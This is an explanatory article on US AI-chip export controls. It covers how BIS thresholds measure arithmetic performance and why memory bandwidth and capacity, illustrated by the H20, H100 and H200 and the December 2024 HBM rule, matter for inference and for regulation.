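# Memory bandwidth and memory capacity as limits in AI chip export controls

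## What do AI chip export limits measure, and what does memory do in an AI chip?

United States export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before they ship certain processors to certain countries, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It sorts chips mainly by arithmetic speed, the number of calculations a chip can do per second, adjusted for the size of the numbers involved. But a chip must also fetch those numbers from memory, and in some AI work this takes far longer than the calculations. Since 2024, regulators, legislators and analysts have added or proposed limits on memory too, mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory and occasionally on how much memory it has.

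### Export thresholds

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology whose export it may restrict. The full list is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the online federal regulations. Each entry has a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. An export threshold is a number in an entry. If a chip reaches that number, the seller needs a licence to export it to the destinations the entry covers. Sellers don't need that licence for chips below the threshold, although separate rules about buyers and end uses may still apply.

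A threshold can also determine how officials review a licence application. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse by default, and under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some applications for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip stayed under arithmetic and memory ceilings and the exporter met other conditions.

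The chip controls date from October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The original rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, then made the A800, a version of its A100 for China with links running at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600 (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Where the Chips Fall*). In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the limits on arithmetic performance.

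### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS calls its measure of arithmetic speed total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and it makes up most of the computation in neural networks. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on a datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so an 8-bit operation counts half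 as much as a 16-bit one. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Most AI chips work in several number formats, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP, adding up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. Some chips can run faster by skipping zeros, but BIS counts only the "dense" rate, with nothing skipped. TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak speed, normally the highest figure the manufacturer advertises, so it doesn't measure how fast real programs run.

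The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the applicable area covers all the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories produce. CSIS describes the target as chips that are as efficient as the best but score low on total arithmetic because they are small. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 on a die of 270 square millimetres has a third of the arithmetic that triggers the main limit. Three of these chips together have a TPP of 4,800 on 810 square millimetres of silicon, which is about what one large chip would offer. The small chip's performance density is 5.93, which is high enough for the controls to cover it.

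The entry has two tiers for processors, 3A090.a and the less strict 3A090.b, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either of that tier's rows:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Neither tier applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres. That exemption leaves many gaming cards alone. (A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers one type of memory sold on its own.)

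BIS still uses the same unit, TPP, when it writes new controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November 2026, requires licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. A law firm summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), puts the cut-off at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s. The firm's list of the rule's changes includes several licensing provisions but no change to the numbers in the table above.

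### The parts of an AI chip

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives of them. The processor die at the centre carries a very large number of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia specialised these units for AI. In 2017 Nvidia added "Tensor Cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two 4-by-4 grids and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates, in a single tick of the chip's clock. TPP measures only these arithmetic units.

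The same die holds some static random-access memory (SRAM) as registers and caches. SRAM is extremely fast, but it takes up die area that could otherwise go to arithmetic, so a chip has little of it. Most of the data sits outside the processor die, in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM).

AI chips use DRAM in two main forms. Graphics memory (GDDR) consists of separate chips on the circuit board around the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another in the same package as the processor, with a very wide connection to it. HBM is faster but more expensive. Nvidia began putting HBM in its data-centre GPUs in 2016, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, while its desktop cards still use GDDR. CSIS puts the gain in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second for traditional DRAM to 3.35 terabytes per second for HBM, but the HBM figure is for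 a whole H100, which has five stacks. The gain per stack is closer to 27-fold.

Finally, a chip has links to other AI chips and to the rest of the server. Large models need many chips at once, so these links carry heavy traffic. BIS's January 2026 definitions separate this traffic from memory traffic. "Total DRAM bandwidth" is the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with its DRAM, whether HBM or GDDR. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the combined two-way rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. Traffic to distant DRAM over an external link does not count as DRAM bandwidth if it already counts as interconnect bandwidth.

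Memory capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes, and memory bandwidth is how much of that data the chip can move per second. Adding capacity does not by itself increase bandwidth, just as a bigger water tank does not fill a bucket faster through the same pipe.

Designers can trade memory capacity against bandwidth. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Nvidia employees, compares several hypothetical chips. The baseline, modelled on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has 96 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 4 terabytes per second. Another design has no DRAM and uses only on-chip SRAM. It reads at 117 terabytes per second, nearly thirty times as fast, but holds just half a gigabyte, so a large model would have to be spread over hundreds of such chips.

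### How a language model answers a request

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that developers set during training. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chip combines these with the weights to produce text. The chip does this work in two stages.

In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It applies each weight it fetches from memory to all the prompt's tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched.

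In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights again (all of them, in a standard model), and when it serves one user, it does very little arithmetic with each weight. Davies and colleagues report that decode takes up most of the running time in many applications, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill when it serves its V3 model.

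The chip stores intermediate results for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at each step. Engineers call this store the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result in it). It grows with the length of the text, and each user needs a separate one. For Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, Davies and colleagues put the cache for one user with 64,000 tokens of text at 15.75 gigabytes. The caches for 32 such users take 504 gigabytes, more than the weights, which take about 377. Storing both takes 881 gigabytes, which requires ten of the baseline chips for capacity alone.

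Serving several users together is called batching, and the number of requests in one step is the batch size. Batching reduces memory reads per user because the chip reads the weights once per step and uses them for every request. It doesn't reduce reads of the KV caches, because each user's cache is useful only to that user.

Davies and colleagues reduce all of this to a short calculation. The time for one decode step is

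step time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes of weights and KV cache ÷ memory bandwidth), plus delays while chips wait for one another

When eight of Davies and colleagues' baseline chips run Llama 3 405B for a single user, they read a combined 32 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 12 milliseconds. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 810 billion operations. At the chips' combined peak of 18,000 trillion operations per second, this arithmetic takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for almost the entire step. Davies and colleagues' full model gives this user 86 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of text and 80 with 128,000.

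They then added users until the memory was full. With 128,000 tokens of text per user, the eight chips produced 519 tokens per second in total, or 43 per user, for about twelve users. With 4,000 tokens each, the total rose to about 17,000 per second, again at 43 per user, for nearly four hundred users. The speed per user was the same because the memory was full in both cases, and reading a full 96 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 steps per second. In this example, memory capacity determines how many users the system can serve, and bandwidth determines how quickly each of them gets an answer.

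Real systems run slower than these ceilings because the calculation assumes that data always arrives just when the chip needs it and that software adds no delay. The gap between the two times is so wide that these assumptions are unlikely to change which one is longer.

### The roofline

The rule behind that calculation is general, and engineers know it as the roofline model. A task runs no faster than the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. To tell which one binds, divide the number of operations in the task by the number of bytes it must fetch from memory. This ratio is the task's arithmetic intensity. Then

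attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The chip has a ratio of its own, peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. If a task's intensity is above the chip's ratio, arithmetic sets the pace, and faster memory would not help. If it is below, bandwidth sets the pace, and more arithmetic units would not help. For the H100 working in 16-bit numbers, the ratio is 989 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion, or about 295 operations per byte. For Davies and colleagues' baseline chip, which they rate in 8-bit numbers, it is about 560. (The number format affects both sides of the comparison.)

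Prefill easily exceeds this threshold. With weights of one byte each, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about 2,000 operations per byte of weights fetched, and arithmetic is the limit on the baseline chip for any prompt much over 280 tokens. Decode for one user gives about 2 operations per byte. A batch of 32 users would raise that to 64 if the chip read only the weights, but it must also read the KV caches, which lowers the figure. Davies and colleagues find 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B at that batch size and 90 for DeepSeek V3. The baseline chip could use about 7 per cent of its peak arithmetic at 42 operations per byte and 16 per cent at 90.

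What this means for a rule built on TPP is visible in the designs that Davies and colleagues compared. Three of them share the same arithmetic units on the same 800-square-millimetre die and differ only in their DRAM. The last two columns apply the BIS formulas to their specifications:

| Memory type | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Capacity (gigabytes) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
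| HBM3e | 4 | 96 | 18,000 | 22.5 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 | 18,000 | 22.5 |
| DRAM stacked in 3D | 30 | 36 | 18,000 | 22.5 |

All three fall under 3A090.a with identical scores, because DRAM adds nothing to TPP and its dies do not count towards the applicable area. Their performance in use would differ a good deal. Davies and colleagues estimate that about four times the bandwidth gives each user of a large model about three times as many tokens per second. The gain is less than fourfold because the chips still have to wait for one another.

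The same gap exists at lower performance levels, where it matters more for licensing. A designer can reduce a chip's arithmetic speed until it falls below the TPP limits without slowing its memory, which is broadly what Nvidia did with the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. A limit on arithmetic alone leaves memory bandwidth, the other speed in the roofline, uncapped. Regulators have to judge how much that bandwidth is worth to a buyer and whether BIS can write an effective limit on it.

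## What does total processing performance miss?

The H20, which Nvidia designed after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, shows the gap most clearly. Here it is beside the H100 and the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory:

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
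| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |

The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's product pages. Both pages list arithmetic speeds with zeros skipped, which are twice the dense speeds, so the table halves them. The H20 figures are less official. When a would-be buyer asked for a datasheet on Nvidia's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*), the reply was to contact the sales team. The H20's memory figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. TweakTown's arithmetic speeds match those in an April 2025 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

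The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but 19 per cent more bandwidth and 20 per cent more memory. Its TPP is just under the 2,400 limit in 3A090.b. To stay below that tier's density limit of 3.2 as well, it needs an applicable die area of more than 740 square millimetres. In an early article on the chip, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) concluded that Nvidia had designed it to sit at the edge of both limits.

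### Decode speed for a single user

For one user, the ceiling on decode speed, in tokens per second, is

memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit form. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights 57 times per second. The H100, at 3,350 gigabytes per second, can read them 48 times. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula, bandwidth divided by model size. Each token requires one read of the weights, which takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds, and about 140 billion operations, which take it half a millisecond. Even after Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic capacity, the chip uses less than 3 per cent of it here, and the H100 uses about a third of 1 per cent of its own.

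A figure often cited in the policy debate probably comes from these ceilings. IFP wrote that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference (running a model rather than training it), and argued from this that BIS should control such chips. Its footnote cites Patel and colleagues, who put the lead at "over 20%" on 9 November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the H20 but had not begun mass production. TweakTown later expected mass production in the second quarter of 2024. The public introduction to their article gives the number without a model, batch size or text length. The ratio of the two bandwidths is 1.19, so the 20 per cent may have been calculated from specifications rather than measured in a benchmark. It is a reasonable estimate for decode with few users, but inference also includes prefill.

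The H100 is faster at prefill. A 10,000-token prompt takes the same model about 1,400 trillion operations, which at peak speed the H100 finishes in 0.7 seconds and the H20 in 4.7. The H20 then gains 3.4 milliseconds on every token of the answer, so it needs about 1,200 tokens to catch up. For a single user, the H20 is faster overall only if the answer is longer than about 12 per cent of the prompt. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it replies would easily exceed that length, but a model that summarises a long document in a paragraph would not. Operators can also avoid the H20's slow prefill by running that stage on other machines. Ma and Patterson note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the two stages often run on different servers.

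### Measured speeds

The ceiling assumes that a chip reads memory at full speed the whole time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested this on four Nvidia chips with bandwidths from 300 to 3,350 gigabytes per second. The tests ran three models of 7 to 8 billion weights for a single user, with texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and produced valid results for 44 combinations of chip, model and text length.

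With the shortest text and the Qwen 2.5 7B model, the H100 was less than four times as fast as the L4, the slowest chip, despite having eleven times its memory bandwidth. The L4 took 63 milliseconds per token against a theoretical minimum of 51, so it achieved 81 per cent of its bandwidth. The H100 took 17 milliseconds against a minimum of 4.6, so it achieved 27 per cent.

Chen attributes much of the shortfall to launch overhead. The server's main processor has to start each of the nearly 300 small operations that the GPU performs per token. On a slow chip this delay overlaps with the memory reads, but on a fast chip the reads finish so quickly that the delay becomes a large part of the total time. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence of operations and replays it with one command. Over ten sessions, this cut the H100's average step from 14.8 to 11.8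 milliseconds, but it saved only about 3 per cent on the L4. The result shows that launch overhead does slow the H100, but even with it removed, each step took more than twice the theoretical minimum.

Chen did not test the H20. The closest comparison in his data is between the H100 and the older A100, because the H100 has 64 per cent more bandwidth. The H100 was between 20 and 63 per cent faster per step, depending on the model and text length. With 16,384 tokens, it was 59 to 63 per cent faster for all three models, so nearly all of the extra bandwidth showed up as speed. However, both chips reached only about a fifth of their peak bandwidth in those runs, so something else may also have been slowing them. The H20's 19 per cent lead is likely to shrink in a similar way when texts are short and models are small. A 70-billion-weight model should lose less of it, because each step spends far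 more time reading memory relative to the fixed delays. Commercial serving software also already uses CUDA Graphs, which reduce some of those delays.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found an even larger loss in an unusual setting, a 3-billion-weight model using 32-bit arithmetic to process 32 texts at a time. The H100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the cheaper L40S, but it was faster only on the model's very wide final layer. The other layers were too small to use the H100 fully.

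### The crossover batch size

The H20's lead over the H100 also depends on how many users share the chip. With 8-bit weights, a batch does two operations per byte for each user, so by the roofline rule arithmetic becomes the limit at this batch size:

crossover batch = peak arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The crossover is 296 ÷ (2 × 4.0) = 37 users for the H20 and 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35) = 295 users for the H100. The answers are the same in 16-bit form, because both chips do half as many operations per second and each weight takes twice the space. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the H100 NVL, a version that does fewer operations per second and has faster memory, at about 214 operations per byte for 16-bit numbers, so its crossover is about 214 users.

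Beyond 37 users the H20 can't produce any more tokens in total, while the H100 still can. These are the ceilings for the 70-billion-weight model, counting only the weights:

| Users in the batch | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

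The H20 keeps its full lead over the H100 up to 37 users and has lost it at 44 users. At 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which is the ratio of their TPPs. For a service with many users and short texts, TPP ranks the two chips correctly.

Long texts change the result because the chip must also read each user's KV cache. Suppose 43 people each have a 10,000-token conversation with a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B, with the caches also stored in 8-bit form. The caches add about 70 gigabytes, which doubles the data read at each step. Reading it all takes a pair of H20s about 18 milliseconds and a pair of H100s about 21. The H20s' arithmetic takes only about 12 milliseconds, including the work of comparing each new token with the cached ones. Memory bandwidth is still the limit on both pairs, so the H20s keep their full 19 per cent lead at a batch size where the table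 shows almost none.

Which chip is faster depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. The H20 leads by 19 per cent up to 74 operations per byte, the two chips are level at 88, and the H100 leads above that. For 32 users, Davies and colleagues put the intensity at 42 for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek V3, so the H20 would have its full advantage on the first model and the chips would be about equal on the second. In LIMINAL, their performance model, arithmetic is sometimes the limit even on chips with far more computing power than the H20. This was true of all three DRAM-based designs when they ran DeepSeek V3 with a large batch and short texts.

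### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek V3 and many other recent models are "mixtures of experts". Their weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This shrinks the batch each expert processes, as Yuan and Long (2026) calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as V3, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes only one thirty-second of the batch. The chip must fetch an expert's weights even if only one or two users need them.

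Yuan and Long assume 4-bit weights, which halve the bytes and therefore the crossover batch. The H100 would then need about 148 users to make full use of its arithmetic on an ordinary model, and about 4,700 on DeepSeek-R1. An eight-chip H100 server cannot reach 4,700 users with 32,000 tokens each, because its memory can hold the caches of only about 2,200. The same method gives about 590 users for the H20 on DeepSeek-R1. Both DeepSeek-R1 figures are probably somewhat high, since all tokens share part of the model, and that part benefits from batching as it would in an ordinary model. Still, on models of this type, the H20's low arithmetic performance matters much less until the number of users is in the hundreds.

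Large operators can avoid this problem by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling all their users. Yuan and Long calculate from published benchmarks that one eight-chip H100 server running DeepSeek-R1 uses about 0.6 per cent of its peak arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's service spread the experts over 144 H800s (an earlier export version of the H100) and used 20 to 25 per cent. Yuan and Long estimate that a million tokens cost $21 on the single server with 16 users, compared with $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s.

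IFP reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, which it estimates at 1.3 million chips. These companies have enough users to fill large clusters, so they could have used much more of an H100's arithmetic than a small firm could. "20 per cent faster" therefore probably overstates the H20's value to them for serving the public.

### Memory capacity

TPP also leaves out how much data the memory holds. Chen gives the standard formula for the size of one user's KV cache:

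cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head size is how many numbers are in each key or value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. With one byte per number, each token takes about 164 kilobytes and a 10,000-token conversation takes 1.64 gigabytes. With two bytes per number, the same conversation takes 3.28 gigabytes.

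The weights occupy 70 gigabytes on any chip, and conversations can use only the rest:

| Chip | Memory left after the weights (gigabytes) | Conversations, 8-bit cache | Conversations, 16-bit cache | Total tokens per second, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 250 |
| H20 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 630 |
| H200 | 71 | 43 | 21 | 1,470 |

The H20 has 20 per cent more memory than the H100 but can hold more than twice as many conversations at once, because the model's weights take up most of the H100's memory. The H20's total output is 2.5 times as high. Real systems would hold fewer conversations because they also need some memory as working space.

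The H100 and the H200 are an even better test of memory's effect because their arithmetic performance is identical, and so is their TPP. Nvidia's H200 page compares them on Llama 2 70B, with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 128. One H200 was 1.9 times as fast as one H100, although it has only 1.4 times the bandwidth. Nvidia ran the H200 with a batch of 32 and the H100 with a batch of 8, and the H200's larger memory makes room for the larger batch. This is a vendor's comparison based on preliminary specifications, but the direction agrees with the calculation above.

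Capacity matters less when chips work in groups, because a group can share one copy of the weights. Eight H100s have 570 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 347 of the 10,000-token conversations, and eight H20s have 698 gigabytes, enough for 426. With memory full, each server could produce at most about 14,000 tokens per second, although the H20 server has only 15 per cent of the H100 server's TPP. The limit is memory bandwidth for the H100s and arithmetic for the H20s.

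If the conversations are only 1,000 tokens long, thousands of them fit in memory, and arithmetic becomes the limit on both servers. The ceiling is then about 111,000 tokens per second for the H100s and 17,000 for the H20s. No real system gets near these numbers, because they leave out the time that chips spend waiting for one another. But text length matters a lot to the comparison, since the two servers are about equal with longer conversations and differ by a factor of 6.7 with these short ones.

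### Chips built around memory

Most AI chips can do far more arithmetic than decode needs. Ma and Patterson, two Google researchers, argue that this imbalance has been growing. By their figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Their article, which surveys research directions and reports no new experiments, identifies the main hardware bottleneck for each of several recent trends in language models. Mixtures of experts, reasoning, long texts, and images and video all need more memory capacity and bandwidth. Only diffusion, in which a model produces all its tokens together and then refines them over several passes, mainly needs more arithmetic. If diffusion models replaced today's token-by-token models, TPP would become a better guide to inference speed.

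Yuan and Long propose that designers should build decode chips with less arithmetic and more memory. They suggest that a good decode chip for a small operator would have less than about 64 operations per byte of memory bandwidth and less than about 1 trillion operations per second per gigabyte of memory capacity. The H100's ratios are 591 and 12.4, and none of the eleven chips in their main comparison meets both targets. The H20, which is not in that comparison, comes close, with ratios of 74 and 1.5. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic to get under the TPP limit, and the result suits decode better than the chip it started from, at least relative to the hardware the buyer pays for.

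Yuan and Long's favourite example is the HTX-301, a card from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. The larger version has eight chips made with an old 28-nanometre process and 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, at an estimated price of $19,000. Each chip has a TPP of about 59. The card can hold all of DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion weights take about 400 gigabytes in 4-bit form, and gives one user about 16 tokens per second. These figures need some caution because the speeds are ratings rather than independent measurements, and Yuan and Long thank Skymizer's chief executive for helping with configurations and prices. The card is also slow, and they accept that it can't compete with large GPU clusters on cost. Still, a buyer who needs only a modest speed for a handful of users can run a very large model on chips far below any TPP threshold.

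Other companies are adding bandwidth instead. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes new decode accelerators that keep more data in on-chip SRAM. It argues that using electricity for bandwidth yields more tokens than using it for arithmetic, partly because a GPU's arithmetic units draw power even when idle. But when Davies and colleagues raised the bandwidth in a simulated 128-chip system from 4 to 120 terabytes per second per chip, the gains for each user tapered off after the first doubling or two.

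### Why inference matters for training

When BIS wrote the original rules, it was mainly concerned with training, and a chip that was good only at inference looked less important. IFP argues that this view is out of date because developers now use inference to make better models. They train new models on synthetic data, which is text written by existing models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question or a programming task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

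Writing the attempts is decode, and each attempt at a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens. No user is waiting for an answer, so developers can maximise total output by using the largest batch that fits in memory. The H20's 20 per cent lead in speed for a single user is therefore largely irrelevant, and the comparison of eight-chip servers is a better guide. In that comparison, the H20s roughly match the H100s for texts of 10,000 tokens but fall far behind for short texts. Since reasoning models write long attempts, the H20 is fairly well suited to this part of training.

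In the training steps, however, the chip processes whole texts at once, as in prefill, so arithmetic is usually the limit. This is also true of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and IFP itself notes that the H100 is much better at this. It estimates that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model on about 2,700 H20s would take four to nine months. The same number of H100s, used equally efficiently, would take about three to six weeks. A Chinese developer with both types could generate the attempts on H20s and reserve its H100s for the updates.

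## Which memory limits have US regulators already adopted?

BIS has limited memory three times since December 2024, each time for a different purpose. A fourth measure, from November 2026, caps computing power in foreign data centres but does not limit memory.

| Date | What it covers | Memory limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | HBM sold on its own | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | The seller needs a licence |
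| April 2025 | The H20 and similar chips | Reportedly 1,400 gigabytes per second | The seller needs a licence |
| January 2026 | Controlled AI chips exported to China or Macau | 6,500 gigabytes per second | BIS presumes denial instead of reviewing case by case |
| November 2026 | Chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | None | (The limit is on TPP) |

### December 2024: memory sold on its own

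The first limit applied to memory as a component. US limits on finished chips did not reach the AI processors that Chinese companies such as Huawei were designing for themselves, but these companies depended on imported HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c. The agency reasoned that a faster processor needs more memory capacity and bandwidth to use its full capabilities, which is similar to the reasoning behind the roofline.

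SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, Huawei got its HBM from these companies, most notably Samsung. The rule applies to the Korean companies because they make their HBM with American equipment, and US law claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods made that way. Companies need a licence to ship HBM to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which include China. BIS presumes denial if the recipient is headquartered in one of these places. It presumes approval if the recipient is headquartered elsewhere, such as a Western firm with a plant in China.

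The measure is memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ area of the package or stack

A product falls under 3A090.c if its memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimetres, is greater than 2. Micron rates its 36-gigabyte HBM3E stack at more than 1.2 terabytes per second. Such a stack measures roughly 11 millimetres on each side, or about 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 10, five times the limit. At that speed, the stack would have to cover 600 square millimetres to get down to 2. Micron rates the next generation, HBM4, at over 2.8 terabytes per second, which would require an area of 1,400 square millimetres, much larger than the biggest processor dies.

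BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Ordinary memory is well below it. A GDDR7 chip, the kind used on recent graphics cards, supplies roughly 120 gigabytes per second from a package of about 170 square millimetres, a density of about 0.7. Because the gap between the two kinds of memory is wide, the threshold's exact position matters less than it does for TPP.

BIS limited bandwidth density, or bandwidth per unit of area, instead of bandwidth per stack to prevent an easy workaround. If it had capped each stack at 1,000 gigabytes per second, a manufacturer could have replaced one stack of 1,200 with two smaller ones of 600, and the processor would have received data at the same rate for little extra cost. Splitting the stack this way leaves the density unchanged because it halves both the bandwidth and the area. The control also covers memory that doesn't follow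 the industry's HBM standards if its bandwidth density is above the limit.

The rule's country-wide control begins at a density of 2, but a licence exception allows memory with a density between 2 and 3.3 to go to China without a licence if the sale meets a set of conditions. CSIS mistakenly gives 3.3 as the point where the control begins. An HBM2 stack, a design from 2016, ran at up to about 256 gigabytes per second on a little under 100 square millimetres, so its density is between 2 and 3.3. Its successor, HBM2E, has a density of about 4. CSIS is therefore still right that HBM2 may be sold to China under tight conditions and newer types may not.

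The conditions mostly serve to track the memory. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant that will package it. With limited exceptions, the finished chip must stay below the limits in 3A090. If the packaging plant does not belong to a US or allied company, the exporter must also take the packaged chips back and count the memory units in them. A shortfall of more than 1 per cent is a warning sign, and the exporter has 60 days to resolve it or report it to BIS.

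#### The exemption for packaged processors

The control does not cover HBM that is already in the same package as a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. A stack attached to a simple interface chip remains covered because that chip only passes data along. BIS reasoned that once HBM is part of a larger product, the controls on that product are sufficient.

This is true for an H100, because 3A090.a already covers it. But that control sets limits on TPP and performance density, and the H20 was below both. In early 2025 a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM inside, although it could not buy HBM for its own processor. The 1.3 million H20s that IFP estimated Chinese companies had ordered would have contained about 125 million gigabytes, as much as 3.5 million of Micron's 36-gigabyte stacks. The memory in an H20 is harder to use in another design, but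 a buyer who wants to run language models doesn't need to remove it.

#### A capacity limit for factories

The same rule contains a limit based on capacity, but it applies to factories, not AI chips. BIS restricts what companies may supply to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, and the rule changed which DRAM counts as advanced. The old test was the spacing of features on the die. Manufacturers could get around it by stacking dies, which puts more memory in the same area without shrinking any feature. In December 2024 BIS replaced the spacing test, and DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density is more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified parts of the rule the following month.

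Micron's 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits on about 120 square millimetres. That is 2.4 gigabits per square millimetre, about eight times the December figure, so a Chinese plant that made anything similar would clearly count as advanced. BIS can evidently set a threshold based on how much data memory holds, but it has not done so for AI chips.

### April 2025: the H20 letters

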